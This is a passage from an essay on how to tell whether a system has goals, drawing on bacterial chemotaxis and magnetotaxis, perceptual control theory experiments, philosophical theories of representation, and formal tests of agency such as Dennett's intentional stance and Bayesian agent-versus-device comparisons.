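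A proper test has to make *that rule* counterproductive. Suppose the device adds attractant during the first half-second of every run, then removes much more than it added if the run lasts longer than a second. The cell would do best to tumble early, but the initial rise makes it less likely to tumble, so it would often swim on into the fall. Its hundredth run would go much like its tenth, because its memory covers the concentrations of the last few seconds and nothing in the known mechanism records whether earlier long runs turned out well.

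This is a prediction from the mechanism, not an experimental result, but it distinguishes two kinds of sensitivity that are easy to confuse. The cell is sensitive to where the attractant is, though only in that it detects whether it is getting closer, and it does not detect whether swimming up the gradient benefits it. A rat that follows the smell of food to the same corner every day has the first kind of sensitivity, and if it gives up after finding the corner empty for a week, it has the second as well.

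Biologists have in effect already run devaluation tests, with the galactose and methyl-aspartate that cells swam towards but couldn't use as food. If the outcome is food, these cells fail the test. If the outcome is a higher concentration of the attractant, the experimenter needs another way to devalue it, and it is hard to think of one for these attractants that wouldn't just damage the receptors or the proteins that carry their signals.

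*E. coli* growing on plenty of glucose is a better candidate for a cell that adjusts to what swimming is worth, because it makes few flagella. But this response depends on how well fed the cell is, not on how it got the food. Cells fed by an experimenter would cut back just as much as cells that had found the glucose by swimming, and hungry cells would keep building flagella in water where swimming never led to food. The glucose effect therefore resembles a motivational state more than knowledge of whether swimming leads to food. Some bacteria also steer by the state of their own metabolism, and they might do better on a devaluation test than *E. coli* does with galactose.

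### Does selection supply the missing sensitivity?

Natural selection would eventually change an *E. coli* population's policy of climbing gradients if that policy stopped helping the cells reproduce. Suppose that every attractant became a sign of poison, and that one cell in a million had a mutation that reversed its response. If the mutants left 10% more descendants than the other cells in each generation, they would make up half of the population after about 145 generations, or three days if the cells divided every half-hour.

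Like the thermostat, the cell does not adapt by itself, but the process that produced it would have produced something different if the cell's actions had had different effects. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the cells and natural selection together would count as an agent, as would the thermostat and its designers, though selection often falls short of the best available policy.

One might object that the rat changes its own behaviour, whereas the bacterial population changes by replacing its cells. When pressing stops being rewarded, the same rat presses less. In the bacterial population, no cell need ever stop climbing because climbing has failed. The climbers die or divide more slowly, and other cells replace them. This objection is better than one based on foresight. Designers foresee what a thermostat will do and selection involves no foresight, but that can't be the whole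 difference, because a rat may also adjust only after its presses have gone unrewarded.

The goal would also be different. The check that separated the mouse's cheese from its position also works for selection. Suppose swimming still brought cells food, but food no longer affected how many descendants they left. Selection would stop favouring cells that swam to food. If cells that swam into the cold left more descendants, selection would favour them instead. For the population and selection taken together, food is therefore a means, and leaving descendants is the nearest thing to an end. Someone who says a bacterium is looking for food presumably doesn't mean that its lineage is looking for descendants.

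The strongest case for attributing the purpose to the cell itself comes from philosophers such as Ruth Millikan. As Butterfill explains her view, what an action is for depends on what earlier actions of its kind achieved, if those successes explain why the action occurs now. The agent needn't know this. On this view, a cell's climbing has the function of getting food even when it leads into poison, which clarifies what it means to say that Pfeffer's bacteria made a *mistake*.

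Something can have a function without having a purpose of its own. The heart's function is to pump blood, but few people would say that it is trying to. When Butterfill applies this kind of explanation to rats, he also assumes that the rat itself intends to get the sugar solution, and he relies on devaluation to show this. Heyes and Dickinson make the same distinction. They argue that intention depends on whether the individual's own psychological processes are rational, not on whether evolution has made its behaviour well adapted. Adapted and rational behaviour look alike in natural conditions, so only unnatural conditions can distinguish them.

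Whether an individual can give up a rule matters more to judging purpose than whether it learned the rule in its own lifetime. A rat born knowing that a certain lever gives food could still act purposively, provided that it stopped pressing when it no longer wanted the food or found that the lever had stopped working.

### Is a bacterium an agent?

By this section's criterion, the evidence suggests that chemotaxis in a single *E. coli* is not purposive. Philosophers disagree about whether that also means the cell is not an agent.

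Fermín Fulda argues that agency doesn't require cognition. He thinks that people who tie the two together must treat bacteria either as little machines, though they are too adaptable for that, or as thinkers, though they are too limited in what they can respond to. He proposes that an agent is something that can respond to affordances, the opportunities and dangers that its surroundings offer it, and that this ability comes in degrees. The looking-glass cell fits his view well, since it would reach the source by swimming in the "wrong" direction, and we wouldn't have to suppose that it knew what it was doing. Pfeffer's poisoned salt solution is a harder case for him, because it offered the bacteria no opportunity and they swam in anyway.

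Tyler Burge also accepts agency without representation, but he bases it on the difference between what an organism does and what happens to it. A *Paramecium* that swims off by beating its cilia in a coordinated way is acting, and one that a current sweeps along is not. The same distinction applies to *E. coli*, since Brownian motion turns the cell passively, while a run requires its flagella to work together. Burge can accept every negative result in this section because he doesn't require an agent to track whether its actions benefit it. His notion of agency is correspondingly weak. We can use it to say that the cell swims and that swimming serves its needs, but not that the cell swims in order to meet them.

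Hugh Desmond sets a higher standard, on which an agent has to weigh goals. This is attractive because weighing gives a goal a role inside the agent. Something that can pursue only one end may just be following a routine, but if it gives up some of one end for more of another, both must somehow influence what it does.

In 1974, Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractant and a repellent at once, and found that the cells' response depended on which stimulus was stronger. Different receptors act on the same kinase, CheA, and the cell responds to their combined effect, which is a simpler explanation than that it weighs up the two stimuli. Jennings's green *Paramecium*, which enters the dark only when it has oxygen to spare, comes closer to weighing one need against another.

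Barandiaran and Rama's criteria are that an agent starts, adjusts and ends its behaviour in relation to a goal. Separating these conditions is useful because *E. coli* doesn't meet them equally well. It runs and tumbles even in plain water, so an attractant isn't what starts it swimming. It does adjust the length of its runs to the gradient, but it has no special response to arriving, and cells that reach the top of the gradient keep swimming. A hungry rat that sets off for food, changes its route when a door is shut and stops to eat would meet all three conditions much more clearly.

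A 2025 critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology* rejects the whole dispute because calling organisms agents adds nothing empirical to biology. Chemotaxis is about the best case for this view. Biologists can use a cell's receptors, methylation and recent surroundings to predict when it will tumble, and Fulda and Desmond could agree on every prediction while disagreeing about whether the cell is an agent. Even the prediction that *E. coli* would reach the source in a looking-glass runway came from the mechanism, not from a theory of agency.

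The objection is less convincing for rats. Adams and Dickinson didn't know which brain circuits control a rat's lever-pressing, but they asked whether the rat pressed because of what pressing achieved. That question led them to an experiment that separated purposive behaviour from a habit that looked the same.

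## Which variable is the goal: a state inside or an outcome outside

A driver who holds a car at 50 miles an hour normally also holds the speedometer needle at 50. An observer can't tell from watching the car and the needle which one the driver is trying to keep at 50. The observer would have to make the two speeds differ, for example by fitting a faulty speedometer. The same difficulty arises with any agent that detects outcomes through its senses, because whatever brings about the outcome usually also produces a particular signal inside the agent.

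### Controlling what is perceived

The driver controls the reading, according to the theory Hershberger used to explain his chicks' behaviour. William Powers (1978) argues in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* that organisms control their inputs, not their outputs. An agent compares what it senses with an internal reference value and acts to reduce the difference. Powers treats all other effects of its actions as side effects, because effects the agent doesn't sense can't change what it does next.

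He describes the agent's situation with a simple equation:

input = effect of the agent's action + effect of the disturbance

If the input stays at its reference value, the action must be cancelling the disturbance. An observer who doesn't know which input the agent is controlling sees only that the action closely follows the disturbance, and may conclude that the disturbance triggers the action. Powers's example is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug moves, the bird's head turns just as far. The head has to turn exactly that far to keep the bug's image still on the retina, so an observer can learn little about the bird's nervous system from the match.

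Powers also applies the equation to animals that press a lever for food. If a rat gets one pellet for every ten presses and prefers six pellets a minute, it should press 60 times a minute. With two free pellets a minute, it should press 40 times, and with six, it should stop. Free food does reduce pressing, which psychologists often take as evidence that the rat is sensitive to the contingency between pressing and food. In Powers's model, the rat need not have noticed any change in the contingency, because it is keeping its food supply steady. The experiments with two foods don't rule this out, since a rat might control its supply of each food separately.

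The model also predicts that the rat will press twice as fast if each pellet requires twice as many presses. The psychologist Richard Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, reports that animals respond more as the number of presses required rises, up to a point, and then respond less. He thinks the equation can produce both the increase and the decrease if its constants have suitable values, but this flexibility also makes the equation harder to refute.

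Diagrams in *The Study of Living Control Systems* show the controlled variable in the environment and the perception of it inside the agent. As long as the senses work normally, the two change together, so an observer can call either the goal without making a wrong prediction.

### Disturbing a candidate

In Powers's test for the controlled variable, the experimenter guesses which variable the agent is controlling, disturbs it, and compares how much it changes with how much it would be expected to change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it changes much less than expected because of the agent's actions, the agent is probably controlling it. The experimenter then blocks the agent's perception of the variable. If the agent was controlling it, control should fail.

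The disturbance is essential for telling whether behaviour is purposeful. In the web demonstration *Detection of Intention*, three cars follow a red one, but only one of them does so on purpose. The three move alike until the viewer changes the red car's path, and then only the one following on purpose changes course with it.

Marken measures the result with a stability factor:

stability factor = expected variance / observed variance

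Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. A factor near 1 means nothing is opposing the disturbance, and a factor well above 1 suggests control.

Suppose a joystick moves a square and a diamond on a screen by the same amount, and a computer adds a different disturbance to each. The table gives their positions at four moments, where zero is the centre of the screen.

| Quantity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Variance |
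|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | −3 | 2 | 3 | −2 | 6.5 |
| Disturbance to square | 4 | −2 | −4 | 2 | 10 |
| Position of square | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disturbance to diamond | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| Position of diamond | 0 | −1 | 6 | −5 | 15.5 |

If the joystick and the disturbances were unrelated, their variances would add. The square's expected variance is 6.5 + 10 = 16.5, but its observed variance is only 0.5, so its stability factor is 16.5 / 0.5 = 33. The diamond's expected variance is 6.5 + 9 = 15.5, which equals its observed variance, so its factor is 1. The person is holding the square still, and the diamond's movements are a side effect.

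### Which object does the person mean to move?

Marken published an experiment of this kind in 1983. A person used a joystick to move either a square or a diamond back and forth in any way they liked, and switched to the other shape whenever a tone sounded. Both shapes moved all the time, and their paths did not show which one the person meant to move. A computer continuously calculated the stability factor for the square.

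Marken tested two people, one of whom ("RM") was presumably himself. The factor was between 1.20 and 2.01 at the end of periods when they were meant to move the square, and between 0.73 and 1.14 at the end of periods for the diamond. These factors are much lower than 33 because the people were deliberately moving the square, which adds to its observed variance. If the intended movement has twice the variance of the disturbance, even perfect control gives a factor of only 2.

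When someone moved the joystick without looking at the screen, the factor was below Marken's threshold of 1.2 in six of seven periods. In the seventh it was 1.26, a false alarm. With this threshold, each period has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so one in seven isn't surprising.

In one version of the demonstration on Marken's web page *The Test for the Controlled Variable*, the user's mouse moves three cartoon characters at once. The program calculates how strongly each character's movements correlate with the disturbance to it and picks the one with the lowest correlation, which is the character the user is protecting from its disturbance.

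The method can also detect goals that depend on the positions of several objects. Powers showed people four cursors, two of which moved up when the other two moved down. People could hold any one cursor still, keep two level with each other while both moved up and down, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted at least 16 such possibilities, and a person could control only one at a time. An experimenter who tested only the four cursor positions would have found no controlled variable in most of these cases. A negative result therefore shows only that the agent isn't controlling any of the variables tested.

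### The knot and the dot

People who can only watch do much worse at this task than Marken's computer. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a film of two people drawing on a whiteboard, with their pens joined by two rubber bands knotted together. The person on the left was told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, and did so by moving in the opposite direction to the other person.

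None of the hundred or so viewers in the first study worked this out. Many thought the person was copying the other's movements or drawing a picture, such as two kangaroos boxing. In a second, online study, 26 of the 203 people who were new to the film gave the right answer. Telling viewers to watch the knot hardly helped. Five of those 40 viewers were right, compared with four of the 39 who had watched the pen.

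The researchers also built a model of the person on the left that only kept the knot at a reference position. The model had no goal of drawing kangaroos, but it drew them anyway, with pen movements that correlated 0.98 with the person's.

The model fitted best when the reference position was slightly to one side of the dot. Its typical error was then 3% of the range of movement, compared with 7% when the reference was exactly on the dot. Willett and colleagues conclude that the person, who saw the board at an angle, was keeping the knot where it *looked* as if it was over the dot. If so, the inner and outer goals differed, but the evidence is weak. Letting the reference position vary was bound to improve the fit, and the measurements came from a camera with its own angle of view. A better test would be to move the person's head, keep the camera still and see whether the knot shifted.

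Even if it did, the person's goal might still have been to have the knot over the dot. Someone who learned that the angle was misleading would presumably move the knot and accept that it looked wrong, just as a driver who learns that the speedometer reads low will let the needle settle below 50. Powers could reply that these people are now controlling a more complex perception, which includes what they know about the angle or the speedometer. Even then, only an agent that can use one source of information to correct another can show, by giving up the misleading signal, that its goal was something beyond that signal.

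### What is the bacterium after?

*E. coli*'s swimming has at least five candidate goals. The cell might be trying to reach food, to reach a high concentration of attractant, to keep the concentration around it rising, to keep the activity of CheA (the enzyme that carries the receptors' signal) at its reference value, or to survive. Four experiments are enough to distinguish all five from one another. The middle columns of the table show what each goal predicts.

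| Experiment | Food | High attractant | Rising attractant | Steady activity | Survival | What *E. coli* does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of methyl-aspartate, which it can't metabolise | Ignores it | Climbs | Climbs | Doesn't climb | Ignores it | Climbs |
| Methyl-aspartate at the same level everywhere, first weak, then strong | No lasting change | Searches less when strong | No lasting change | No lasting change | No lasting change | No lasting change |
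| Gradient of a food that its attractant receptors don't bind | Climbs | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Climbs | Reports conflict |
| Gradient of an attractive food mixed with penicillin | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs | Doesn't climb | Stays out | Probably climbs |

The methyl-aspartate gradient is the most informative of these because it provides the attractant without the food. The cells climb it, as in the recordings that Lee and McShea used. This is evidence against food being the variable that guides the cell, but the function of that guidance may still be to find food. Similarly, a person who likes sweet things may choose an artificially sweetened drink, even though the taste for sweetness may have evolved because it led to sugar.

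The second experiment tests whether the cell's goal is a high concentration of attractant or a rising one. If the goal were a high concentration, the cell should behave differently once it reached one. But *E. coli* adapts, and soon tumbles as often in a strong solution as in a weak one.

Adding penicillin to a food source makes feeding there reduce a cell's chance of survival. Penicillin kills bacteria mainly while they are growing, so a cell that swims into the food and feeds is more likely to die than one that stays outside and starves for a while. *E. coli* cells will probably swim in unless penicillin itself repels them. This would be a somewhat unfair test of whether they want to survive, because they could not detect the danger.

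### Steady activity or rising concentration

Powers's test requires that the agent's *actions* oppose disturbances to the variable. Steady CheA activity may seem the natural choice to a control theorist, because the activity returns to a reference value after a disturbance, but methylation restores it even in a cell that is stuck to glass and cannot swim.

Swimming opposes some changes in activity and prolongs others. A run down the gradient raises activity above the reference value, so the cell soon tumbles, which tends to end the disturbance. A run up the gradient lowers activity below the reference value, but the cell keeps running, which keeps activity low. A cell that swam to keep its activity steady would do better to swim at right angles to the gradient.

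In 1983, Steven Block, Jeffrey Segall and Howard Berg exposed cells stuck to glass to an exponentially rising concentration of the attractant methyl-aspartate. For as long as the concentration rose, the cells' motors spent more time than usual turning in the direction that produces runs. The cells could not use methyl-aspartate as food, so the result also shows that a rising attractant can produce this response without feeding them.

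In *Random-Walk Chemotaxis* (1989), Marken and Powers argued that the cell's goal is a rising concentration of attractant. They proposed that the cell senses how fast the concentration is changing, compares this with a reference rate, and tumbles sooner if the rate is too low. They also gave people a similar problem, in which a dot moved across a screen and each key press sent it in a random new direction. People could still bring the dot to a target by timing their presses, pressing quickly when it was heading the wrong way and waiting when it was heading the right way. Reward could not have taught them which movement to make, since a press was as likely to make things worse as better.

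This is a good description of how the cell climbs, but the rate of change would do poorly on Powers's test. Suppose the concentration rises by 1% every 100 micrometres. A cell drifting up the gradient at 1.7 micrometres a second experiences an average rise of 0.017% a second. If the experimenter lowers the concentration everywhere by 0.1% a second, the cell would have to climb about 10 micrometres a second faster to cancel the disturbance. From what is known of the mechanism, its drift would hardly change. "Rising attractant" describes the direction in which *E. coli* biases the rate of change, but the cell does not hold that rate near any value, so it is not a controlled variable in the full sense.

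This candidate also has an inner version, a *fall in CheA activity* from any cause. Warming the water distinguishes the two, because the serine receptor responds to temperature as well as to serine. Gradual warming normally makes *E. coli* tumble less, even though the concentration of attractant is not rising. If the goal is whatever the cell's movements respond to, the inner signal is therefore a better candidate than any chemical outside the cell.

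### Steering by metabolism

Adler had found that glycerol does not attract *E. coli*, but in 1997 Igor Zhulin and colleagues reported that low concentrations of it do. The attraction required the cells to metabolise the glycerol, and it disappeared when lactate was already supplying them with energy. The researchers concluded that the cells were responding to a change in their own energy level, a behaviour called energy taxis.

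The effect of lactate resembles the devaluation of a rat's food. The cell could still use the glycerol, but the glycerol no longer affects its energy, so the cell stops approaching it. The cell doesn't need to have learned anything about glycerol, because it responds directly to the energy it gains. *E. coli* therefore has at least two ways of finding food, and what it is after depends on which one it is using. Gladys Alexandre and colleagues reported in 2000 that energy taxis dominates the behaviour of the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*.

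*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes a simulation of a very simple cell that steers only by the state of its metabolism. The cell has no receptors for particular chemicals. Its metabolism turns outside chemicals into the cell's own components, and the state of that metabolism influences when the cell tumbles. The simulated cells gather where their metabolism runs well, whichever chemicals are responsible. A poison that slowed the metabolism would therefore affect their movement even if none of their ancestors had met it. Pfeffer's bacteria, by contrast, swam into mercuric chloride because the salt mixed with it attracted them.

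The model is a proof of concept with simplified chemistry. It shows that an inner state can be the controlled variable of a swimming cell, but not how common this mechanism is. Suppose an experimenter lowers such a cell's energy by adding an inhibitor to the water on one side. The cell's energy should recover if it is free to swim away, but stay low if it is stuck to glass. Movement here opposes the disturbance to the cell's energy, whereas it did not oppose disturbances to the activity of CheA.

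A cell that steers by its metabolism uses a signal closer to what matters for its survival, so fewer things can mislead it. But energy is not the same as survival, and the cell would be attracted to a chemical that gave it energy now and killed it an hour later.

### Bacteria with a compass

Bacteria that follow magnetic fields are the example philosophers have argued about most in the debate over inner and outer goals. Richard Blakemore described them in 1975, after finding them in mud from Massachusetts. Each cell contains magnetosomes, which are tiny magnetic crystals enclosed in membranes and usually arranged in a chain. The earth's field turns the cell like a compass needle, and the flagella push it along the field line. Dead cells line up too, so the alignment requires no sensing.

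In the northern hemisphere, Earth's magnetic field slopes downwards to the north, so cells that swim north also swim down, towards the low-oxygen water and mud that suit them. Cells in the southern hemisphere mostly swim south, which also takes them down. If an experimenter reverses the field with a magnet, northern cells swim up towards oxygen that can harm them.

Swimming towards magnetic north normally also takes the cell towards low oxygen. Reversing the field separates these two outcomes, and the cell follows the field. The philosophers who discuss the example agree about what the cell does but disagree about whether it has made a mistake. That depends on what its magnetic state is supposed to correspond to, which they call the state's content.

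Fred Dretske introduced the example in *Misrepresentation* (1986). He held that a state can misrepresent something only if it has the function of indicating that thing. The magnetosomes can be described as having the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, in which case the magnet makes them misrepresent. They can equally be described as having the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, which they do correctly even beside the magnet. The cell then comes to harm only because the field no longer leads to low oxygen. Dretske saw nothing in so simple a system that favoured the first description.

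He thought an agent's state could be about a thing, rather than one of its signs, only if the agent had several ways of detecting that thing. Even then, someone could say that the state indicates "either this sign or that one". He therefore added that the agent must be able to learn new signs, so that no fixed list of signs could be what the state indicates. The driver who discovers that the speedometer is faulty can meet this condition by learning to judge speed from something else, such as the time between milestones.

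In *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan looked instead at the parts of the cell that *use* the magnetic state. The flagella push the cell whichever way it is pointing. This helped past cells survive when it took them to water without oxygen, and their survival explains why the system exists. On her view, the state therefore represents the direction of oxygen-free water, whether or not the cell can detect oxygen, and a cell beside the magnet misrepresents that direction.

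Millikan's account gives a definite answer where Dretske found none, but critics doubt that the answer is right. Karen Neander argued that content should reflect what a sensory system has the function of responding to. On this view, the bacterium's state represents the magnetic field, and the cell beside the magnet is unlucky but not in error. This fits how a biologist would look for a fault, since repairing the magnetosomes would not help.

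Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's account in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimus. A mutation lets some kimus see red, and they like it, so they climb a hill each morning towards the red light of dawn. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley, and so the trait spreads. Millikan's account implies that the kimus' state represents the absence of snorfs, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one. It seems more natural to say that they see something red. The bacterium is in a similar position if it can't detect oxygen, though our intuitions about what kimus see may not carry over to a cell with no vision.

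Burge denies that there is any content to argue about. An organ can fail to do what it evolved to do without representing anything. For example, a heart can stop pumping. By his standard, we can fully explain the episode with the magnet by saying that the field turned the cell and that this response normally helps it.

This last view seems the safest for cells that just swim the way they are pointing. Attributing content to them predicts nothing beyond what we can already predict from the field, the flagella and the history of selection. It may still be useful to say that the system serves to bring about low oxygen and that the magnet prevents this outcome, but this is a claim about function.

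### Oxygen sensing and cells that swim south

Many real bacteria can detect oxygen, unlike the one in the philosophers' example. Richard Frankel and colleagues reported in 1997 that cells of a marine strain called MC-1 gather in a narrow band at a preferred oxygen level, which is low but not zero. The cells swim along the magnetic field, and the oxygen level determines which way they go. When there is too much oxygen, a cell from the northern hemisphere swims in the direction that normally leads down, and when there is too little, it swims back.

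Oxygen is therefore a much better candidate for a controlled variable than direction. If the oxygen level rises where the cells are, they should move until it is back near the preferred level, and if they are held still, it should not return. Millikan's description of what the magnetic state represents also needs changing, since these cells do not settle in oxygen-free water. She could say instead that the state represents which way is down, and that the cell combines this with information about oxygen.

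The oxygen sense doesn't let MC-1 correct a misleading field. If an experimenter reverses the field while oxygen is high, the cell swims up, meets more oxygen and keeps going, much as Hershberger's chicks chased their food away. The cell has two sources of information, but the field gives it a line to swim along and oxygen determines which way it goes. Neither source can reveal an error in the other, so the cell doesn't meet Dretske's condition.

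*Magnetospirillum magnetotacticum* compares oxygen levels over time, as *E. coli* does with attractants, and turns back when the oxygen level gets worse. It uses the magnetic field only as a line to swim along. Reversing the field should therefore not mislead it, although the same experiment seems to cause an error in the other species.

In 2006, Sheri Simmons, Dennis Bazylinski and Katrina Edwards described Massachusetts pond bacteria that responded to high oxygen by swimming south. In the northern hemisphere, swimming south should take them up, towards more oxygen. The bacteria lived alongside north-seeking cells, and Simmons and her colleagues wrote that this conflicted with current models of how magnetotaxis benefits bacteria. Perhaps the cells behave differently in the pond, where oxygen is scarcer than under a microscope, or perhaps magnetotaxis benefits them in some other way.

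South-seeking cells are a particular problem for Millikan's account, which derives content from how the behaviour helped the cell's ancestors. Until biologists know how swimming south helped them, we can't use her account to determine what the cells' magnetic state represents. On Neander's account, the state still represents the direction of the field, and an observer can confirm with a magnet that the cells follow the field.

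## Whether the goal belongs to the agent or to the observer's description

Millikan and Neander disagree about what a magnetic bacterium's state represents, but both assume the question has an answer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that such questions always have one. On his view, an agent has a goal if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as rational. If an observer could predict the behaviour equally well by attributing either of two goals, no deeper fact would make one attribution correct.

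Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the "intentional stance". Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, quotes his instructions for adopting it. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and then predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

### Real patterns

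Dennett (1991) argues in *Real Patterns* that goals are more than convenient fictions. He shows six frames of 900 dots, all made by a program that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones and adds varying amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, there are so many exceptions that using the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

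Goals can shorten descriptions in the same way. A complete record of a walker's steps through a hundred mazes would be much longer than "it took the shortest route to B, except at these steps". The pattern is in the behaviour, so it need not correspond to any one thing inside the walker. Dennett calls this position mild realism. It lies between Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view that the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation.

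Robert Nozick objected that beings who could calculate every physical cause would not need goals to explain behaviour. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, Dennett replied that they would be missing something real. Biologists are already close to this position with *E. coli*, and Dennett's reply is somewhat persuasive in that case. Someone who predicted every tumble from the chemistry might not notice that two mechanisms, attractant receptors and energy taxis, both tend to bring the cell to food.

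Dennett's standard is easy to meet, though. "It steps right four times in five" is shorter than a list of steps, so it also describes a real pattern. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter standard based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. If the system clearly has the pattern, a short program should be enough to interpret it that way.

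### Mental states without rationality

The intentional stance combines two assumptions, that the agent has beliefs and desires and that it acts rationally on them. Datteri argues that an observer can make either without the other. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on, and two people think the robot wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do whatever is rational. The second expects it to follow a rule, "if the dock is in a room, turn towards that room". Both correctly predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. If a chair is in the way, only the first has a reason to expect a detour.

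Researchers who study whether people take the intentional stance towards robots have mostly tested whether people attribute beliefs and desires to them. Some ask people how much a face looks as though it has a mind. In the most developed questionnaire, people see a robot in 34 illustrated scenes and choose between a description that mentions mental states and one that doesn't. Datteri points out that their answers don't show whether they expect the robot to act rationally. He cites the 1995 experiment with the jumping circle as a better model. That experiment tested whether participants expected rational action, but not whether they attributed beliefs and desires to the circle.

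Dennett never defined rationality. "What then do I say rationality is? I don't say," he wrote. Anyone who wants to turn the intentional stance into a calculation therefore has to supply a definition.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, supply one and use it to calculate the probability that something is an agent. They compare two kinds of description. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. A "device" has a table that gives its response to each input. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

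P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

In the test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The observer can describe it as an agent that wants one of the balloons, or as a device that uses a lookup table to choose its next move from its last move and whatever is in the cell ahead. There are more than a hundred trillion possible lookup tables, even before allowing for random deviations. The observer doesn't know which balloon or lookup table is the right one, so the calculation averages over all of them. The table below gives the odds for several paths.

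| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it is longer and the balloon is harder to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would favour the device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the odds favoured the agent by hundreds of trillions to one. The path was the same in both calculations, so the odds measure how well one description explains the path compared with the other,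 not how certain it is that the triangle has a goal.

The choice of descriptions also matters in the other cases. When the triangle followed the walls, the comparison strongly favoured the device description. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the comparison did not include that goal because their agents could want only balloons. The random path was classed as a device's only because the agent description fit it worse. A rule of choosing each of the four directions with equal probability makes that path about 20 times as probable as the device description does.

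Suppose that B stays to the right of the walker on a line, and that the rival to "it wants B" is a device that steps right four times in five wherever B is. The two descriptions give every path the same probability, so an observer who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million steps. The observer can separate them by moving B to the left, as with "towards B" and "away from A". Three steps left would then favour "it wants B" by 64 to 1.

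Moving B rules out only that one device. A device that could detect B might follow the rule "step towards B four times in five", which would match the agent's behaviour wherever B is. To tell the agent and this device apart, the observer could put each in a maze with a wall in front of B. The device would spend most of its time pressed against the wall, whereas an agent that wanted B should go round it. The observer could add rules for walls and dead ends, but the list would grow with each new kind of obstacle, while the description "it wants B" would stay the same length. The case for a goal therefore gets stronger as the agent copes with a wider variety of situations.

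*E. coli* would probably do badly on such a test. Most cells should linger at a filter that lets only attractant through, as in the earlier example, even if they could get round it by first moving down the gradient. "It tumbles less when the concentration rises" predicts this behaviour and is about as short as "it wants to reach the source", which does not predict it.

Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat as a borderline case, because the descriptions "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their clearest example of a useful goal is a network that plays Go purely by reacting to the board. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, but the description "it wants to win" is very short.

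A device description can include a general program for pursuing goals, plus the particular goal. If an observer compares descriptions only by program length, the agent description can therefore be shorter by no more than the length of that general program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, which gives the agent description a larger advantage. The observer has to choose between these measures, because the behaviour doesn't determine which kind of simplicity to prefer.

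### Every system has a goal, if any goal will do

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, asked what happens if an observer may attribute any goal and any beliefs to a system. Their observer knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer imagines an environment that the system might believe it is in, and an event in it that counts as success. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment, which needn't resemble the real one.

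They found that every system has a permissible attribution. For example, one could say that a stone believes nothing it does will make any difference, so lying still is as good as anything else. If a system never acts at random, one could even say it believes that doing anything other than what it does would make success impossible, which makes its behaviour the *only* best option.

No combination of goal and beliefs makes random behaviour uniquely rational, because if a mixture of two actions is best, either action alone would be just as good. This applies to the walker, which takes a wrong step one time in five, and to *E. coli*, which tumbles at random.

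The result can change if the agent has limited memory. For example, a driver might need to turn off at the second of two identical junctions but be unable to remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he misses the exit. His best policy is to toss a coin at each junction. Random tumbling might similarly be the best policy for a cell that can't steer, even though a cell that could steer would have a better one.

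McGregor and colleagues also show how the goals an observer attributes to an agent affect the beliefs the observer should attribute to it. Suppose an agent can't tell whether it has already succeeded, but there is a 0.9 chance that it has. Action A would bring a second success if it has, and action B would bring a first if it hasn't. If the agent wants to succeed at least once, it should choose B, because A could only repeat a success. An observer who didn't know the agent's goal might conclude from its choice of B that it was confident it hadn't succeeded.

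The general result challenges the comparison of agents with devices, because even perfect knowledge of behaviour can't show that a system belongs to a special class with goals. Orseau and colleagues can reply that the trivial attributions are useless. An attribution such as "It believes that it must do exactly this" has to include a full description of the behaviour, so it is no shorter than that description. This reply is good but relies on a preference for short descriptions. McGregor and colleagues accept that some attributions are more fruitful than others and that their framework doesn't yet rank them. The framework therefore leaves out the part of Dennett's view that makes the intentional stance better suited to a dog than to a stone.

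### Goal-directedness as a score

Another approach is to choose a goal and ask how well it predicts. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a mouse that starts in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. They model a mouse that wants the cheese and makes mistakes at random, and adjust β, the reliability of its choices, until the model fits the real mouse as well as possible. The score is the model's advantage over random guessing:

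score = average of ln P(action | goal, best β) − ln P(action | random choice)

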